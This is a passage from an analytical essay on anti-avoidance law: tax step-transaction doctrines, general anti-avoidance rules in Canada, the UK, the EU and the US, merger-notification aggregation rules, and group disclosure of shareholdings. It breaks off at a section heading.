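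Prior intent mattered more, and the judges inferred it mainly from negotiations and conduct. An independent business reason for a later step can keep it separate. The Penrods had such a reason because their relationship with McDonald's broke down after the merger. By contrast, The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) describes a company that sold a subsidiary at a loss and then bought back all the subsidiary's assets except one grocery store. Each agreement depended on the other, so the court joined them and denied the loss.

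Treasury regulations later settled the issue disputed in the two McDonald's cases. Under them, a seller's later sale of the shares to an unrelated buyer generally does not affect continuity of interest. This rule is much easier to apply because nobody has to prove what the sellers planned, but it also lets sellers take part in a tax-free merger while intending to cash out immediately afterwards.

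### Steps that never happened

According to The Tax Adviser, the Tax Court has compared a typical scheme to a journey from A to D with unnecessary stops at B and C. Judges may ignore those stops, but they generally may not add a stop at E just because the taxpayer would have owed more tax on that route.

The leading case is *Grove*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1973. The owner of a construction company gave some of its shares to a university, and the company later bought them back. The IRS argued that the company had really paid the owner, who had then given the cash to the university. The court refused to tax him on a payment he had never received.

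In *Esmark, Inc., et al. v. Comm* (1988), Esmark wanted to dispose of its energy business. Mobil bought a large block of Esmark's shares from the public and exchanged them with Esmark for the business. The IRS wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold the business to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares. The Tax Court rejected this version because it required steps that had not occurred. Mobil had really owned the shares, even though Esmark had an overall plan and tax was a significant reason for the plan's form.

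This limit matters less for cash deposits. Three deposits of $9,000 and one of $27,000 leave the customer with the same balance, so a bank can add them up without inventing any steps. A company can often reach the same position by several direct routes with different tax bills, and without the limit the IRS could pick the one with the highest tax. But the limit also lets a planner make a scheme hard to recast by giving each step a lasting effect on who owns what.

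### The British cases

British judges developed a similar rule for what they call a composite transaction. In *Ramsay* (1981), a company bought a ready-made tax scheme in which it made two loans and shifted value from one to the other. This produced a tax-exempt gain and a matching loss that the company hoped to deduct. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss.

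*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) extended this approach to steps that did not cancel out. A family that wanted to sell its companies first exchanged its shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which then sold the companies to the buyer. The House of Lords treated this as a direct sale by the family. Lord Brightman required that the steps form a preordained series, whether or not a contract bound the parties to complete it, and that at least one step have no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. These conditions combine something close to the American end-result test with a business-purpose requirement.

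Four years later, in *Craven v White*, the House of Lords refused by three votes to two to join a similar exchange and sale, because the sale was still uncertain when the owners made the exchange. The Tax Court had taken much the same view in *Weikel* (1986), where a taxpayer set up a company while still negotiating to exchange its stock for that of a public company. Building uncertainty into a scheme does not always keep its steps separate. In *Scottish Provident* (2004), the House of Lords joined the steps even though the designers had deliberately included a small risk that the scheme would not work as planned.

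### Whether unpredictable tests deter

Critics complain that the American tests overlap and that taxpayers can't tell which one a court will use. Courts have been especially inconsistent about the interdependence test. In the McDonald's case, the Seventh Circuit objected that the Tax Court had made it indistinguishable from the binding-commitment test. Five years later, in *Penrod*, the Tax Court called it a variation of the end-result test.

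Judges also confuse the tests with similar doctrines. In *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit set aside a ruling that had treated a loss-making sale of a note and a related $24 million payment as one transaction. The lower court had mixed up the step-transaction doctrine with the separate question of whether a deal has economic substance.

Grossberg proposes replacing the three tests with two objective ones. For unrelated parties, judges would ask whether a reasonable person in the other party's position would understand the documents and conduct to show a shared intention to combine the steps. For related parties, who can easily disguise their intentions, judges would ask whether unrelated parties under similar business constraints would have used similar steps.

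The test for unrelated parties would probably give the results the courts reached in the two McDonald's cases, because the Garb-Stern group openly negotiated a way to sell and the Penrods did not. It would work less well where the parties are careful to leave no sign of their plan. The test for related parties doesn't depend on such signs, but judges would have to imagine a deal between strangers of a kind that may not exist in practice.

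Unpredictability may help deter schemes, because a taxpayer who can't find the exact boundary may stay well away from it. Suppose a scheme costs *c* to set up and saves *S* in tax if it succeeds. If the taxpayer expects judges to join the steps with probability *p* and would then owe a penalty of *F* on top of the tax, the scheme is worth trying when (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *c* + *pF*. With no penalty, a scheme that costs $100,000 and could save $1 million is worth trying if *p* is below 90%. A $400,000 penalty lowers that threshold to about 64%. A vague test without a penalty is therefore a weak deterrent, particularly since the IRS may never examine the scheme.

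The broader tests can still make avoidance more expensive. The Tax Adviser recommends that taxpayers avoid binding commitments to later steps, give each transaction its own business purpose, and ensure that each carries real economic risk. Parties who trust each other can easily leave a promise out of a contract, but they can lose a lot of money by taking a real risk.

Uncertainty also harms people who aren't running a scheme. The Penrods' lawyers drafted a request for an IRS ruling before the merger, but McDonald's was in a hurry and they never sent it. The family won in court twelve years later.

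Decided cases may make the doctrine look less predictable than it is. When the answer is obvious, one side has good reason to concede or settle, so the disputes that reach judgment tend to be close. The decisions also leave out taxpayers who abandoned a plan because an adviser warned them about the doctrine.

Two large cases in 2026 were decided under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress has written into the tax code, rather than under the three tests. In February the Tax Court disallowed a $714 million deduction that came from a series of transactions among related parties, according to PwC's *Tax Court analyzes application of economic substance doctrine* (2026). In April the Tenth Circuit denied a refund of nearly $110 million to a company that had used a four-step plan to shelter a gain from tax (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*, 2026).

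Judges who use that doctrine still have to decide which steps make up the transaction, and Grossberg notes that they have sometimes used step-transaction reasoning to do so. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the court in *Liberty Global* examined the whole restructuring rather than its individual parts. The case was easier because the company had conceded that its first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax.

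## General anti-avoidance rules behind precise thresholds

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the US tax code in 2010, after judges had used it for decades. Lawmakers in Canada, the UK and the EU have enacted general anti-avoidance rules, which let officials and judges deny a tax benefit even when each step taken to get it was permitted.

Canada's *Income Tax Act* contains both an exact aggregation rule and a general anti-avoidance rule. The exact rule makes financial firms add up a client's international electronic transfers over 24 hours, much as Canadian banks do with cash. The general rule, section 245, comes immediately afterwards and has no dollar threshold or lookback window, so a taxpayer cannot get around it just by waiting.

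### Why exact rules were not enough

Canada's Parliament enacted section 245 of the Income Tax Act in 1988 to break a cycle in which it banned each newly discovered scheme with a specific rule. As Justice Malcolm Rowe explained in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), each new rule made the Act more complicated, sometimes opened another loophole, and came too late for transactions already completed. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue was $1.2 billion below the initial forecast, and finance officials blamed this largely on companies' unexpected use of past losses.

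Legal theorists call a precise law a *rule* and a broadly worded one a *standard*. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow compared them by when officials work out what the law requires. Legislators work out the details of a rule before people act, while judges work out those of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply and to get legal advice about.

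Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends mainly on how often people will use the law. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than 100 cases. This is a good reason to use a fixed amount for cash reports, which US banks file by the million, and a standard for tax schemes that advisers design one at a time. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules.

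David Weisbach pointed out in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that taxpayers can change how often a type of transaction occurs. Drafters concentrate on common transactions and may tax rare ones wrongly, which does little harm as long as they stay rare. But planners look for these mistakes and rearrange their clients' affairs to benefit from them. The one-day window for cash deposits has the same weakness, since few customers would split one sum of cash into deposits over several days if they had nothing to gain.

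Weisbach argued that backing rules with a standard lets legislators keep the rules simpler by leaving out rare cases, because planners can no longer profit from them. This works only if judges will apply the standard to people who have complied with an exact rule, and Canadian judges have disagreed about when to do so.

### The three questions in section 245

A Canadian judge applying section 245 asks whether the taxpayer got a tax benefit, whether there was an avoidance transaction, and whether that transaction was abusive.

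A tax benefit is usually easy to establish, since any deduction reduces tax. In other cases the judge has to compare what the taxpayer did with what they might reasonably have done if there had been no tax to save.

The second question is about purpose, and judges also use it to add steps together. One tax-driven transaction is enough to bring in the whole series it belongs to. In *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada took its test for linking steps from *Craven v White*, the British case about a share exchange and a later sale. Under that test, a series consists of steps planned in advance to produce a result, with no practical likelihood that they will not happen as planned.

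Canadian law then extends the series to related transactions completed "in contemplation of" it. The judges took this to mean "because of" or "in relation to" the series, and they applied it to events before and after the main avoidance transaction. A later step could therefore count as part of the series in Canada even if it was still uncertain at the outset, like the sale in *Craven*.

Most disputes depend on the third question. The judge first works out Parliament's purpose in enacting the provisions the taxpayer relied on, and then asks whether the result of the transactions defeats that purpose. If it does, the tax authority can disallow a deduction, assign income to someone else or treat a payment as a different kind.

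Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, bought trailers for $120 million in December 1996, borrowing about $100 million of the price from a bank. It leased them to an intermediary, which leased them back to the seller. The seller paid all its rent in advance, and the intermediary deposited an amount equal to the loan to cover its own lease payments. Canada Trustco therefore took very little financial risk. In 1997, it deducted $31.2 million of the trailers' cost from $51.8 million of leasing income.

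Both sides accepted that this was an avoidance transaction with a tax benefit. The government argued that the deduction was meant for people who had really put money at risk. The Supreme Court of Canada let the lender keep its deduction, holding that the law based it on "cost", meaning the price paid, and that Parliament had mentioned economic risk expressly where it wanted risk to matter. In the companion case, *Mathew*, the court applied the same principles and ruled against taxpayers who had claimed other people's losses.

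### A company sold without a change of control

*Deans Knight* is closer to structuring, because the parties arranged a deal to stay just outside an exact test. A Canadian company can deduct past losses from later profits, but loses this right if someone acquires control of it and its old business stops. Control normally means owning enough shares to elect most of the board.

Forbes Medi-Tech had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits, but no profits to use them against. In 2008 a venture capital company called Matco paid $3 million for a debenture, which is debt, that it could convert into 79% of Forbes's shares but only 35% of the voting shares. Forbes's new parent company, Newco, kept the other 65% of the voting shares, and Matco guaranteed that Newco would receive at least $800,000 for them.

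Newco formally remained in control, but it had agreed not to issue or sell Forbes's shares, merge the company or borrow in its name without Matco's consent. Forbes could only examine and pursue a business opportunity that Matco would find. If Newco refused the opportunity, it would lose the guaranteed payment.

Matco found a fund manager that wanted to invest in corporate debt. Forbes moved its old assets and debts to Newco, changed its name to Deans Knight, and raised more than $100 million from the public in March 2009. It then offset its investment income with nearly $65 million of the old losses and other deductions.

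The trial judge found avoidance but no abuse, because Matco had not gained effective control of the majority of votes. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision, and in 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the reversal by seven votes to one. Rowe distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. Share control was the means Parliament used to stop unrelated investors from buying a company to use its losses in a different business, which Matco had done.

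Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, thought that the share-control test was itself Parliament's policy. Parliament used a broader test of control elsewhere in the Act but not here. Because the gap was easy to foresee, she inferred that Parliament had probably meant to leave it open.

She identifies a difficulty with putting a standard behind a threshold. A judge who looks past the threshold is carrying out the law if the threshold roughly approximates the harm that legislators want to prevent, but overriding it if the threshold is a deliberate compromise about how much to allow. Rowe's answer fits the facts of *Deans Knight* better, because Forbes kept almost nothing except its tax deductions. It would be less convincing if part of the old business had survived.

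EY's *Supreme Court of Canada applies GAAR in Deans Knight* (2023) notes that Parliament had by then amended the Act. The new rule covers someone who acquires more than 75% of a company's shares by value without gaining control, if one of the main reasons for not taking control was to avoid the loss restriction. This gives honest buyers a clearer limit, but a planner can aim for 74%, and only the general anti-avoidance rule could then stop the plan.

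### The 2024 amendments

Until 2024, a transaction escaped section 245 if its primary purpose was something other than the tax benefit. Now the tax benefit must not be *one of the main purposes*. A company that restructures partly for business reasons and partly for tax can therefore no longer succeed on the second question by showing that the business reasons were stronger.

Parliament also told judges to treat a significant lack of economic substance as an important sign of abuse. One possible indicator is that the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss stay essentially the same, for example because money moves in a circle or because of the timing between steps. Another is that the expected tax benefit exceeds the expected non-tax return.

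These changes weaken the reasoning in *Canada Trustco*, where the court gave little weight to the lender's lack of risk. They do not necessarily reverse the result, because a lack of substance only "tends to indicate" abuse and a judge must still consider why Parliament allowed the deduction.

The amendments added a penalty of 25% of the tax avoided. The penalty does not apply if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction under the reporting rules, or reasonably relied on guidance or a court decision about an identical or almost identical transaction.

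### The British and European rules

The UK adopted a narrower rule in the Finance Act 2013. It applies if a tax advantage is one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement is abusive. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the relevant tax provisions.

Under the *double reasonableness* test, the judge asks whether a reasonable person could think the taxpayer's actions were reasonable, rather than whether the actions were in fact reasonable. If informed people could reasonably disagree, the taxpayer wins. The judge considers whether the steps were contrived or abnormal and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

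HMRC, the UK tax authority, has the burden of proof and must normally consult an advisory panel of outside experts before it uses the rule. Three panel members give an opinion on whether the arrangement was reasonable. The opinion is not binding, but a court must take it into account. In the first published opinion, in 2017, panel members found against a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses under the rule can owe a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

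Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive has required member states to have a general anti-avoidance rule for corporate tax since 2019. National authorities must ignore an arrangement if it is not genuine and one of its main purposes was to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. Splitting a scheme into steps does not take it outside the rule, because an arrangement may have several steps.

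The EU test is probably easier for a tax authority to meet than the British one because it doesn't require a second reasonableness test or review by a panel, although member states can add their own safeguards.

### When economic substance is "relevant"

Under section 7701(o) of the US tax code, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax. Before 2010, some courts accepted either condition alone.

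The conditions apply only to a transaction to which the doctrine is "relevant", a word Congress did not define. Congress told judges to decide relevance as if it had never enacted the section, so they must look to earlier cases, which rarely treated relevance as a separate question.

In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court ruled against a couple who had deducted payments to supposed insurance companies. The court held that it must decide relevance separately, before applying the two conditions, and it did so by looking at how earlier courts had treated similar deductions. All the court's judges agreed, according to EY (2026).

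The Tenth Circuit took a broader view in April 2026 in ruling on Liberty Global's four-step plan to shelter a gain. The company had claimed a $2.4 billion deduction. According to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*, the majority found the doctrine relevant at least whenever a taxpayer mechanically uses the code to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. This test is close to the third Canadian question, but section 7701(o) contains no rule giving the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt.

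Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court refused in August, with only three of the twelve judges voting for a rehearing. Dissenting from that order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), Judge Allison Eid agreed that the company had tried to exploit a loophole. But she objected that the majority's test left too much to courts and the government, and she preferred the approach in *Patel*.

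Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the majority. It argues that the section merely clarifies a doctrine judges already had, so the question is whether that older doctrine applies. This reading fits the instruction to proceed as if Congress had never acted, but it does little to help a taxpayer predict whether the doctrine will apply.

The dispute matters partly because a taxpayer who loses under the doctrine owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% without adequate disclosure, and good faith is no defence. *Patel* also established that disclosure must come with the original return (National Law Review, *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*, 2025). In May 2026 the Tax Court relied on *Patel* when it allowed 40% penalties against Curtis Kadau, the owner of a metal-coating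 business (Bloomberg Law, *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says*, 2026).

### The objection from the rule of law

People should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and a general anti-avoidance rule makes this harder. It also gives officials and judges more discretion. Côté warned of "unbounded judicial discretion" in *Deans Knight*, and *Blurred Lines* (Ding, 2023) described the decision as paving the way to a "results-driven" regime.

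American critics make a similar complaint about the IRS. The National Taxpayers Union (2026), in a brief supporting Liberty Global, accused the agency of refusing to publish guidelines and choosing "regulation by litigation". Crowell & Moring's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win* says that examiners have raised the doctrine more often while projects to produce guidance appear to have stalled permanently. Conventus Law reports that an industry group also argued that it is unfair to impose automatic penalties on people who relied in good faith on the code's express terms.

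Rowe replied that section 245 affects few taxpayers, mostly sophisticated ones who can assess the risk. Deans Knight had warned investors in its prospectus that the tax authority might challenge the deductions. This shows that the company knew of the risk, but not that it could have predicted the ruling, on which the judges disagreed.

The objection is weaker when the taxpayer loses only the tax benefit. A person who splits cash deposits may go to prison, whereas a company that loses a section 245 case but faces no penalty pays roughly the tax it tried to avoid. Penalties strengthen the case for clear notice, which Canada partly provides through its exception for transactions that match earlier guidance or decisions.

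The burden of proof is another safeguard. In Canada the taxpayer must disprove the tax benefit and the avoidance purpose, but the government must prove clear abuse. This protects taxpayers in close cases but lets some abusive schemes through. Britain's panel adds a check before a case reaches court, though its members do not hear witnesses, so they can't settle disputes about what the parties intended.

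Advance rulings offer the most certainty, because a taxpayer can ask before acting. Canada's tax authority gives them on section 245, but the IRS has long declined to rule on economic substance. Rulings also take time, which the parties to a deal may not have, as in the Penrods' merger with McDonald's. Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose 2011 report led to the British rule, wanted it narrow enough that ordinary taxpayers would not need clearance.

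### Whether the rules reduce avoidance

In theory, a general rule with a penalty should deter some schemes. The scheme in the earlier example, which costs $100,000 and could save $1 million, breaks even at a 90% chance of losing. Canada's 25% penalty lowers that break-even point to 72%, and Britain's 60% penalty lowers it to about 56%. But even a strict rule may deter little if the authorities rarely find the schemes.

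There is little evidence on how general anti-avoidance rules work in practice. *The Effect of the General Anti-Avoidance Rule on Corporate Tax Avoidance in China* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) reported less avoidance among listed companies after China adopted a general rule in 2008. But China also cut its main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% that year, which made avoidance less profitable, so it is hard to say how much of any change came from the rule.

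The same difficulty affects most countries, because a national rule usually applies to every company at once and leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The EU directive may offer a better test, since some member states already had a general rule before 2019 and others had to introduce or strengthen one. Researchers would still have to separate the rule's effect from that of the directive's limits on interest deductions, which most states introduced at the same time.

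## Rules that add up staggered acquisitions and shareholdings

A company can also gain a dominant position by buying one small competitor after another, a practice often called a *roll-up*. Competition authorities usually review a merger in advance only if the companies or the deal exceed a certain size, so a buyer who makes many small purchases may avoid this review. Similarly, an investor can gain control of a listed company by buying its shares a few per cent at a time.

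The EU, Australia and the US all have aggregation rules for mergers, but they link deals in different ways.

| Rule | Deals added together | Lookback window |
|---|---|---|
| EU two-year rule | Same buyer and same seller | 2 years |
| Australian serial-acquisition test | Same buyer, similar products | 3 years |
| US rule for assets | Same buyer and same seller | 180 days |
| US rule for voting shares | Same buyer, shares in the same company | None, because all current holdings count |

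Linking deals by seller works when one owner sells a business in pieces, but not when a roll-up buyer acquires each business from a different seller.

### Two tests in the EU

Under the Merger Regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2004), companies must notify the European Commission of a *concentration*, meaning a lasting change in control of a business, if their turnover is high enough. The main thresholds are met when the companies have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and at least two of them each have an EU turnover of more than €250 million. When a buyer acquires only part of a company, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. A seller could therefore keep the counted turnover below €250 million by selling one division at a time.

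Article 5(2) of the regulation addresses this. It treats transactions between the same parties within two years as a single concentration, which arises on the date of the last one. Suppose a large manufacturer buys three divisions from one seller in January 2026, January 2027 and December 2027, each with an EU turnover of €90 million. The first two total €180 million, but the third brings the total to €270 million, so the three together pass the main threshold. If the parties postpone the third sale until February 2028, the first drops out and the total is only €180 million. (An alternative set of lower thresholds applies to companies with substantial sales in at least three member states.)

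The Commission does not have to prove that anyone meant to avoid review. The European Commission (2008) explained in a notice on how it applies the regulation that the rule exists to stop people from breaking up a sale to avoid review, but that it applies even if the divisions are in unrelated industries. Companies in the same group count as the same party. However, the rule does not apply if another company joins the buyer or seller for only some of the transactions, so a buyer might avoid it by taking a partner into one of the deals.

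The Commission uses a separate test, with no fixed time limit between the transactions, to decide whether several transactions are a *single concentration*. The transactions must be interdependent, meaning that none would have gone ahead without the others. US courts apply a similar interdependence test in tax cases. The usual proof is a condition in the contracts, but the Commission can also rely on the economic facts. A long gap between the deals counts against interdependence.

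Unlike the two-year rule, this test can combine purchases from different sellers, for example when a buyer will take two companies only if it can have both. A roll-up would rarely meet the test, because the buyer usually wants each business whether or not it gets the next one.

### The E.ON and RWE asset swap

Deals are not added together merely because they are interdependent, as the EU's highest court confirmed in a dispute over the German energy market. In March 2018, RWE and E.ON announced three linked deals. RWE would take over some of E.ON's power generation assets. E.ON would take over the distribution and retail business of Innogy, an RWE subsidiary, along with some of its generation assets. RWE would also receive 16.67% of E.ON's shares. The swap left RWE focused on generation and wholesale markets and E.ON on networks and retail customers.

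The Commission reviewed the first two deals separately and approved both in 2019. According to Willkie's *Clarifications on EU Merger Control and Antitrust Rules* (2026), it approved the first without conditions but required remedies for the second. The German competition authority reviewed the share purchase. Municipal energy companies went to court, arguing that the Commission should have treated all three transactions as one concentration.

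The General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted that the deals were interdependent. But it also required that the deals together give the same company or companies control of one or more businesses. An asset swap does not meet this condition, because two companies gain control of different businesses. On 19 March 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed the remaining appeals for the same reason (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice confirms, as the General Court did previously*, 2026).

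Both acquisitions of control were large enough for the Commission to review, so this was not structuring in the usual sense. The challengers wanted the Commission to assess the acquisitions' combined effect on the market. In a smaller swap, one of the purchases could fall below the EU thresholds, and the Commission could then approve or prohibit only the other. National authorities might still review the purchase below the thresholds.

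Reviewing the deals separately also weakened the assessment less than the challengers suggested. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by the German electricity producer EVH* (2023) explains that the Commission may examine linked deals one by one but must consider how they affect each other. Officials can therefore use a related deal as evidence even when they can't add the two deals together.

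### Australia's three-year total

Until 2026, companies in Australia could choose whether to seek clearance for a merger. Since 1 January they have had to notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) of deals above certain thresholds and wait for its decision. The new law also adds up successive acquisitions, a rule aimed at roll-ups.

Australia's merger rules add up the revenue of similar businesses a buyer acquires over three years, including the current purchase, according to the Australian Treasury's *Merger reform thresholds summary* (2025). If the buyer and target together have Australian revenue of at least A$200 million, the buyer must notify once the three-year total reaches A$50 million. If the buyer's group alone has Australian revenue of at least A$500 million, the threshold for that total is A$10 million.

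The test links deals by what the businesses sell, so a buyer can't avoid it by buying from a different owner each time. It also covers purchases by other companies in the buyer's group. Hay, Ellis and Tolhurst (2025), in *ACCC merger reforms coming 1 January 2026*, advise buyers to search their records for the previous three years and to keep a rolling list from then on.

HWL Ebsworth's *New ACCC merger regime* notes that purchases of targets with less than A$2 million in Australian revenue do not add to the total and do not need to be notified themselves.

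Suppose a veterinary group with A$600 million in revenue buys clinics that each have A$2.5 million in annual revenue. The fourth purchase brings its three-year total to A$10 million, so it must notify the ACCC. Now suppose each clinic has A$1.9 million in revenue. If every purchase counted, the sixth would bring the total to A$11.4 million and require notification. But the exclusion leaves these purchases out of the total, so the group can buy 100 such clinics, with A$190 million in combined revenue, without notifying the ACCC of any purchase.

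The exclusion therefore creates a second, lower threshold. A buyer that previously had to keep each target below the single-deal limit, which is A$10 million for a group this size, must now keep each one below A$2 million. This makes a roll-up slower and more expensive because the buyer must find and negotiate with more owners. The lower threshold may be no obstacle in industries where most businesses are already that small.

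Filing fees are a good reason to exclude very small deals. According to ABL's *Guide to Merger Reform* (2026), they start at A$56,800, about 3% of a year's revenue for a clinic earning A$1.9 million. But they also give buyers a reason to prefer targets just below the limit.

A buyer might also try to split the purchase of a larger business. For example, it could buy the three branches of a clinic chain with A$5.7 million in revenue under separate contracts, each for a branch with A$1.9 million in revenue. The Australian Treasury (2025) said in its explanatory statement for a draft of the rules that they included an anti-avoidance provision. Such a provision is easier to apply to a chain that was divided for the sale than to a buyer who picks clinics that were always small.

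The total also excludes purchases already notified to the ACCC under the ordinary thresholds, but it includes those notified only because of the running total. If these were excluded too, each notification would give the buyer a fresh allowance. The veterinary group must therefore notify its fifth A$2.5 million clinic as well as its fourth, unless earlier purchases are by then more than three years old. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Australia's new mandatory merger control regime* also lists exclusions for some assets the buyer no longer holds and for share purchases that do not give control.

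Hay and colleagues point out that Australian law prohibits any acquisition likely to reduce competition substantially, even one below the notification thresholds. But the ACCC has to find out about these smaller deals by some means other than notification.

### The American count

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before completing a large merger. In 2026 the basic threshold is $133.9 million, subject to further tests and exemptions.

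The FTC's regulations add together asset purchases from the same seller within 180 days. If a company buys $80 million of factories from a competitor in January and another $80 million in May, the two count as $160 million. If it waits until autumn to make the second purchase, they count separately.

For voting shares, the test is the total value of what the buyer will hold after the purchase. If an investor bought shares ten years ago that are now worth $100 million and wants to buy another $50 million, the total is $150 million. Waiting doesn't help, because the old shares count for as long as the investor owns them. A rule like this needs no lookback window, since it measures the buyer's holdings instead of recent purchases.

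Neither calculation combines purchases from unrelated sellers. A buyer can therefore spend $600 million on twelve medical practices, each with a different owner and priced at $50 million, without any purchase reaching the threshold.

The regulations also contain a broad anti-avoidance provision. If companies use a transaction or other device to avoid notification, officials disregard it and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. This could in principle cover two sales that the parties planned together and spaced more than 180 days apart, but officials would have to prove that the purpose was to avoid notification.

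Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business shows how the provision works. In 2016 Toshiba urgently needed the money and did not want to wait for competition authorities. A company created for the deal took the voting shares for a nominal sum, while Canon paid about $6 billion for a non-voting share and options to acquire the voting shares later. Formally, Canon had not yet acquired control. The Justice Department alleged that the arrangement was a device to avoid notification, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million.

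The European Commission fined Canon €28 million over the same purchase. In its 2008 notice, the Commission had already said that it would treat "parking" a company with an interim buyer as the first step of a single concentration. Both authorities could easily prove the purpose of the arrangement, since Canon had paid almost the whole price before it formally acquired control.

### The rise and fall of a longer form

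A notification that lists a buyer's earlier deals can also help officials spot a roll-up. On its old form, the FTC asked buyers to list acquisitions from the previous five years in the lines of business where the merging companies overlapped, but not acquisitions of targets with sales and assets of $10 million or less.

In 2023 the FTC proposed asking for ten years of deals and dropping the $10 million limit. The final version, adopted in October 2024, kept the five-year period and the limit, but required the target to list its earlier acquisitions too. It also required many more documents and explanations. The FTC estimated that an average filing would take 68 more hours to prepare.

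The form came into use in February 2025. A year later, in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, a federal judge in Texas set it aside because the FTC had not shown that the benefits justified the costs. Filers then went back to the older form. Even the new form would have done little about the buyer of twelve practices, who never has to file one.

### A Texas anaesthesia company

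In 2012 the private equity firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe created U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which then bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas. In September 2023 the FTC sued both companies, alleging that they had bought up the large practices in Houston and Dallas and then raised prices. It challenged both the series of acquisitions as a whole and individual deals.

The FTC could bring this case without an aggregation rule because US law prohibits monopolisation and mergers of any size that may substantially reduce competition. Officials can therefore challenge a roll-up after the purchases have been made, and under the merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in December 2023, they may examine a whole series of acquisitions. But the FTC sued eleven years after the first purchase. By then the practices had long been operating as one company,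 which makes it harder to restore the original competitors.

The court also had to decide whether the FTC could sue Welsh Carson, an investor in U.S. Anesthesia Partners, along with the company itself. Welsh Carson had started with a majority stake but had reduced it to about 23% by the time of the lawsuit. In May 2024 Judge Kenneth Hoyt dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson but let the case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners continue. The statute the FTC had used to sue in federal court applies to someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and he held that receiving profits from a minority stake did not meet that description.

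The FTC then pursued Welsh Carson through its own administrative process. Under a consent order announced in January 2025, the firm agreed to freeze its investment in the company, keep only one seat on its board, and get approval before making new investments in anaesthesia. It must also give the FTC advance notice of certain deals involving other hospital-based doctors. For this firm, the order largely closes the gap in the general rules, because new anaesthesia investments need approval even when they are too small to require notification.

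U.S. Anesthesia Partners settled in 2026, so the case will end without a final judgment on whether its purchases were unlawful as a series. The next company to attempt a roll-up can still dispute that theory.

### When shareholders count as a group

Rules on large shareholdings usually measure an investor's total stake, like the American merger rule for voting shares. In the US, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the stake and, if it may seek to influence control of the company, its plans. This gives other shareholders and the company's managers early warning of a possible takeover. Since 2024, investors have had five business days to file the full disclosure, down from ten calendar days.

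Ten funds with 4.9% each would own 49% of a company without any of them passing the 5% disclosure threshold. Congress therefore provided that people who act together as a group "for the purpose of acquiring, holding, or disposing of" a company's shares count as one person. If the ten funds are a group, they must disclose their holdings once the total passes 5%.

It is hard to tell a group from investors who independently had the same idea. Funds read the same accounts, talk to one another and often buy the same shares. In *CSX v. TCI*, a US railway company sued two hedge funds, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI) and 3G, which wanted to change how it was run. The funds disclosed in December 2007 that they were a group, but CSX said they had already been one for months.

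In June 2008 Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed with CSX. The funds denied having an earlier agreement, but he inferred one from their relationship, conversations and trading pattern, and found that they had formed a group no later than February 2007. He barred them from further violating the disclosure rules but let them vote the shares they had bought in the meantime, because he thought earlier decisions prevented him from stopping them. Shareholders elected four of the funds' candidates to the board.

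On appeal in 2011, the Second Circuit sent the case back for a more precise finding on whether and when the funds had formed a group to deal in CSX shares they owned outright. Much of the funds' exposure to CSX came from swaps, contracts with banks that paid out according to the share price but did not transfer any shares. Acting together only on the swaps was not enough to form such a group. The judges could not agree on whether an investor with swaps should count as the owner of the shares that the banks bought to cover them.

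If investors count as a group only when they have agreed to act together, they can coordinate by hints instead. But a looser test could turn ordinary conversations between shareholders into disclosure violations and discourage them from questioning managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which administers the disclosure duty, tried to resolve this problem in guidance it issued in 2023. Under the guidance, investors can form a group without an express agreement if they take concerted action towards a common purpose, but not merely by exchanging views on a company. An investor who is about to disclose a large stake and tips off others so that they will buy first may form a group with those who buy.

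### Three per cent every six months

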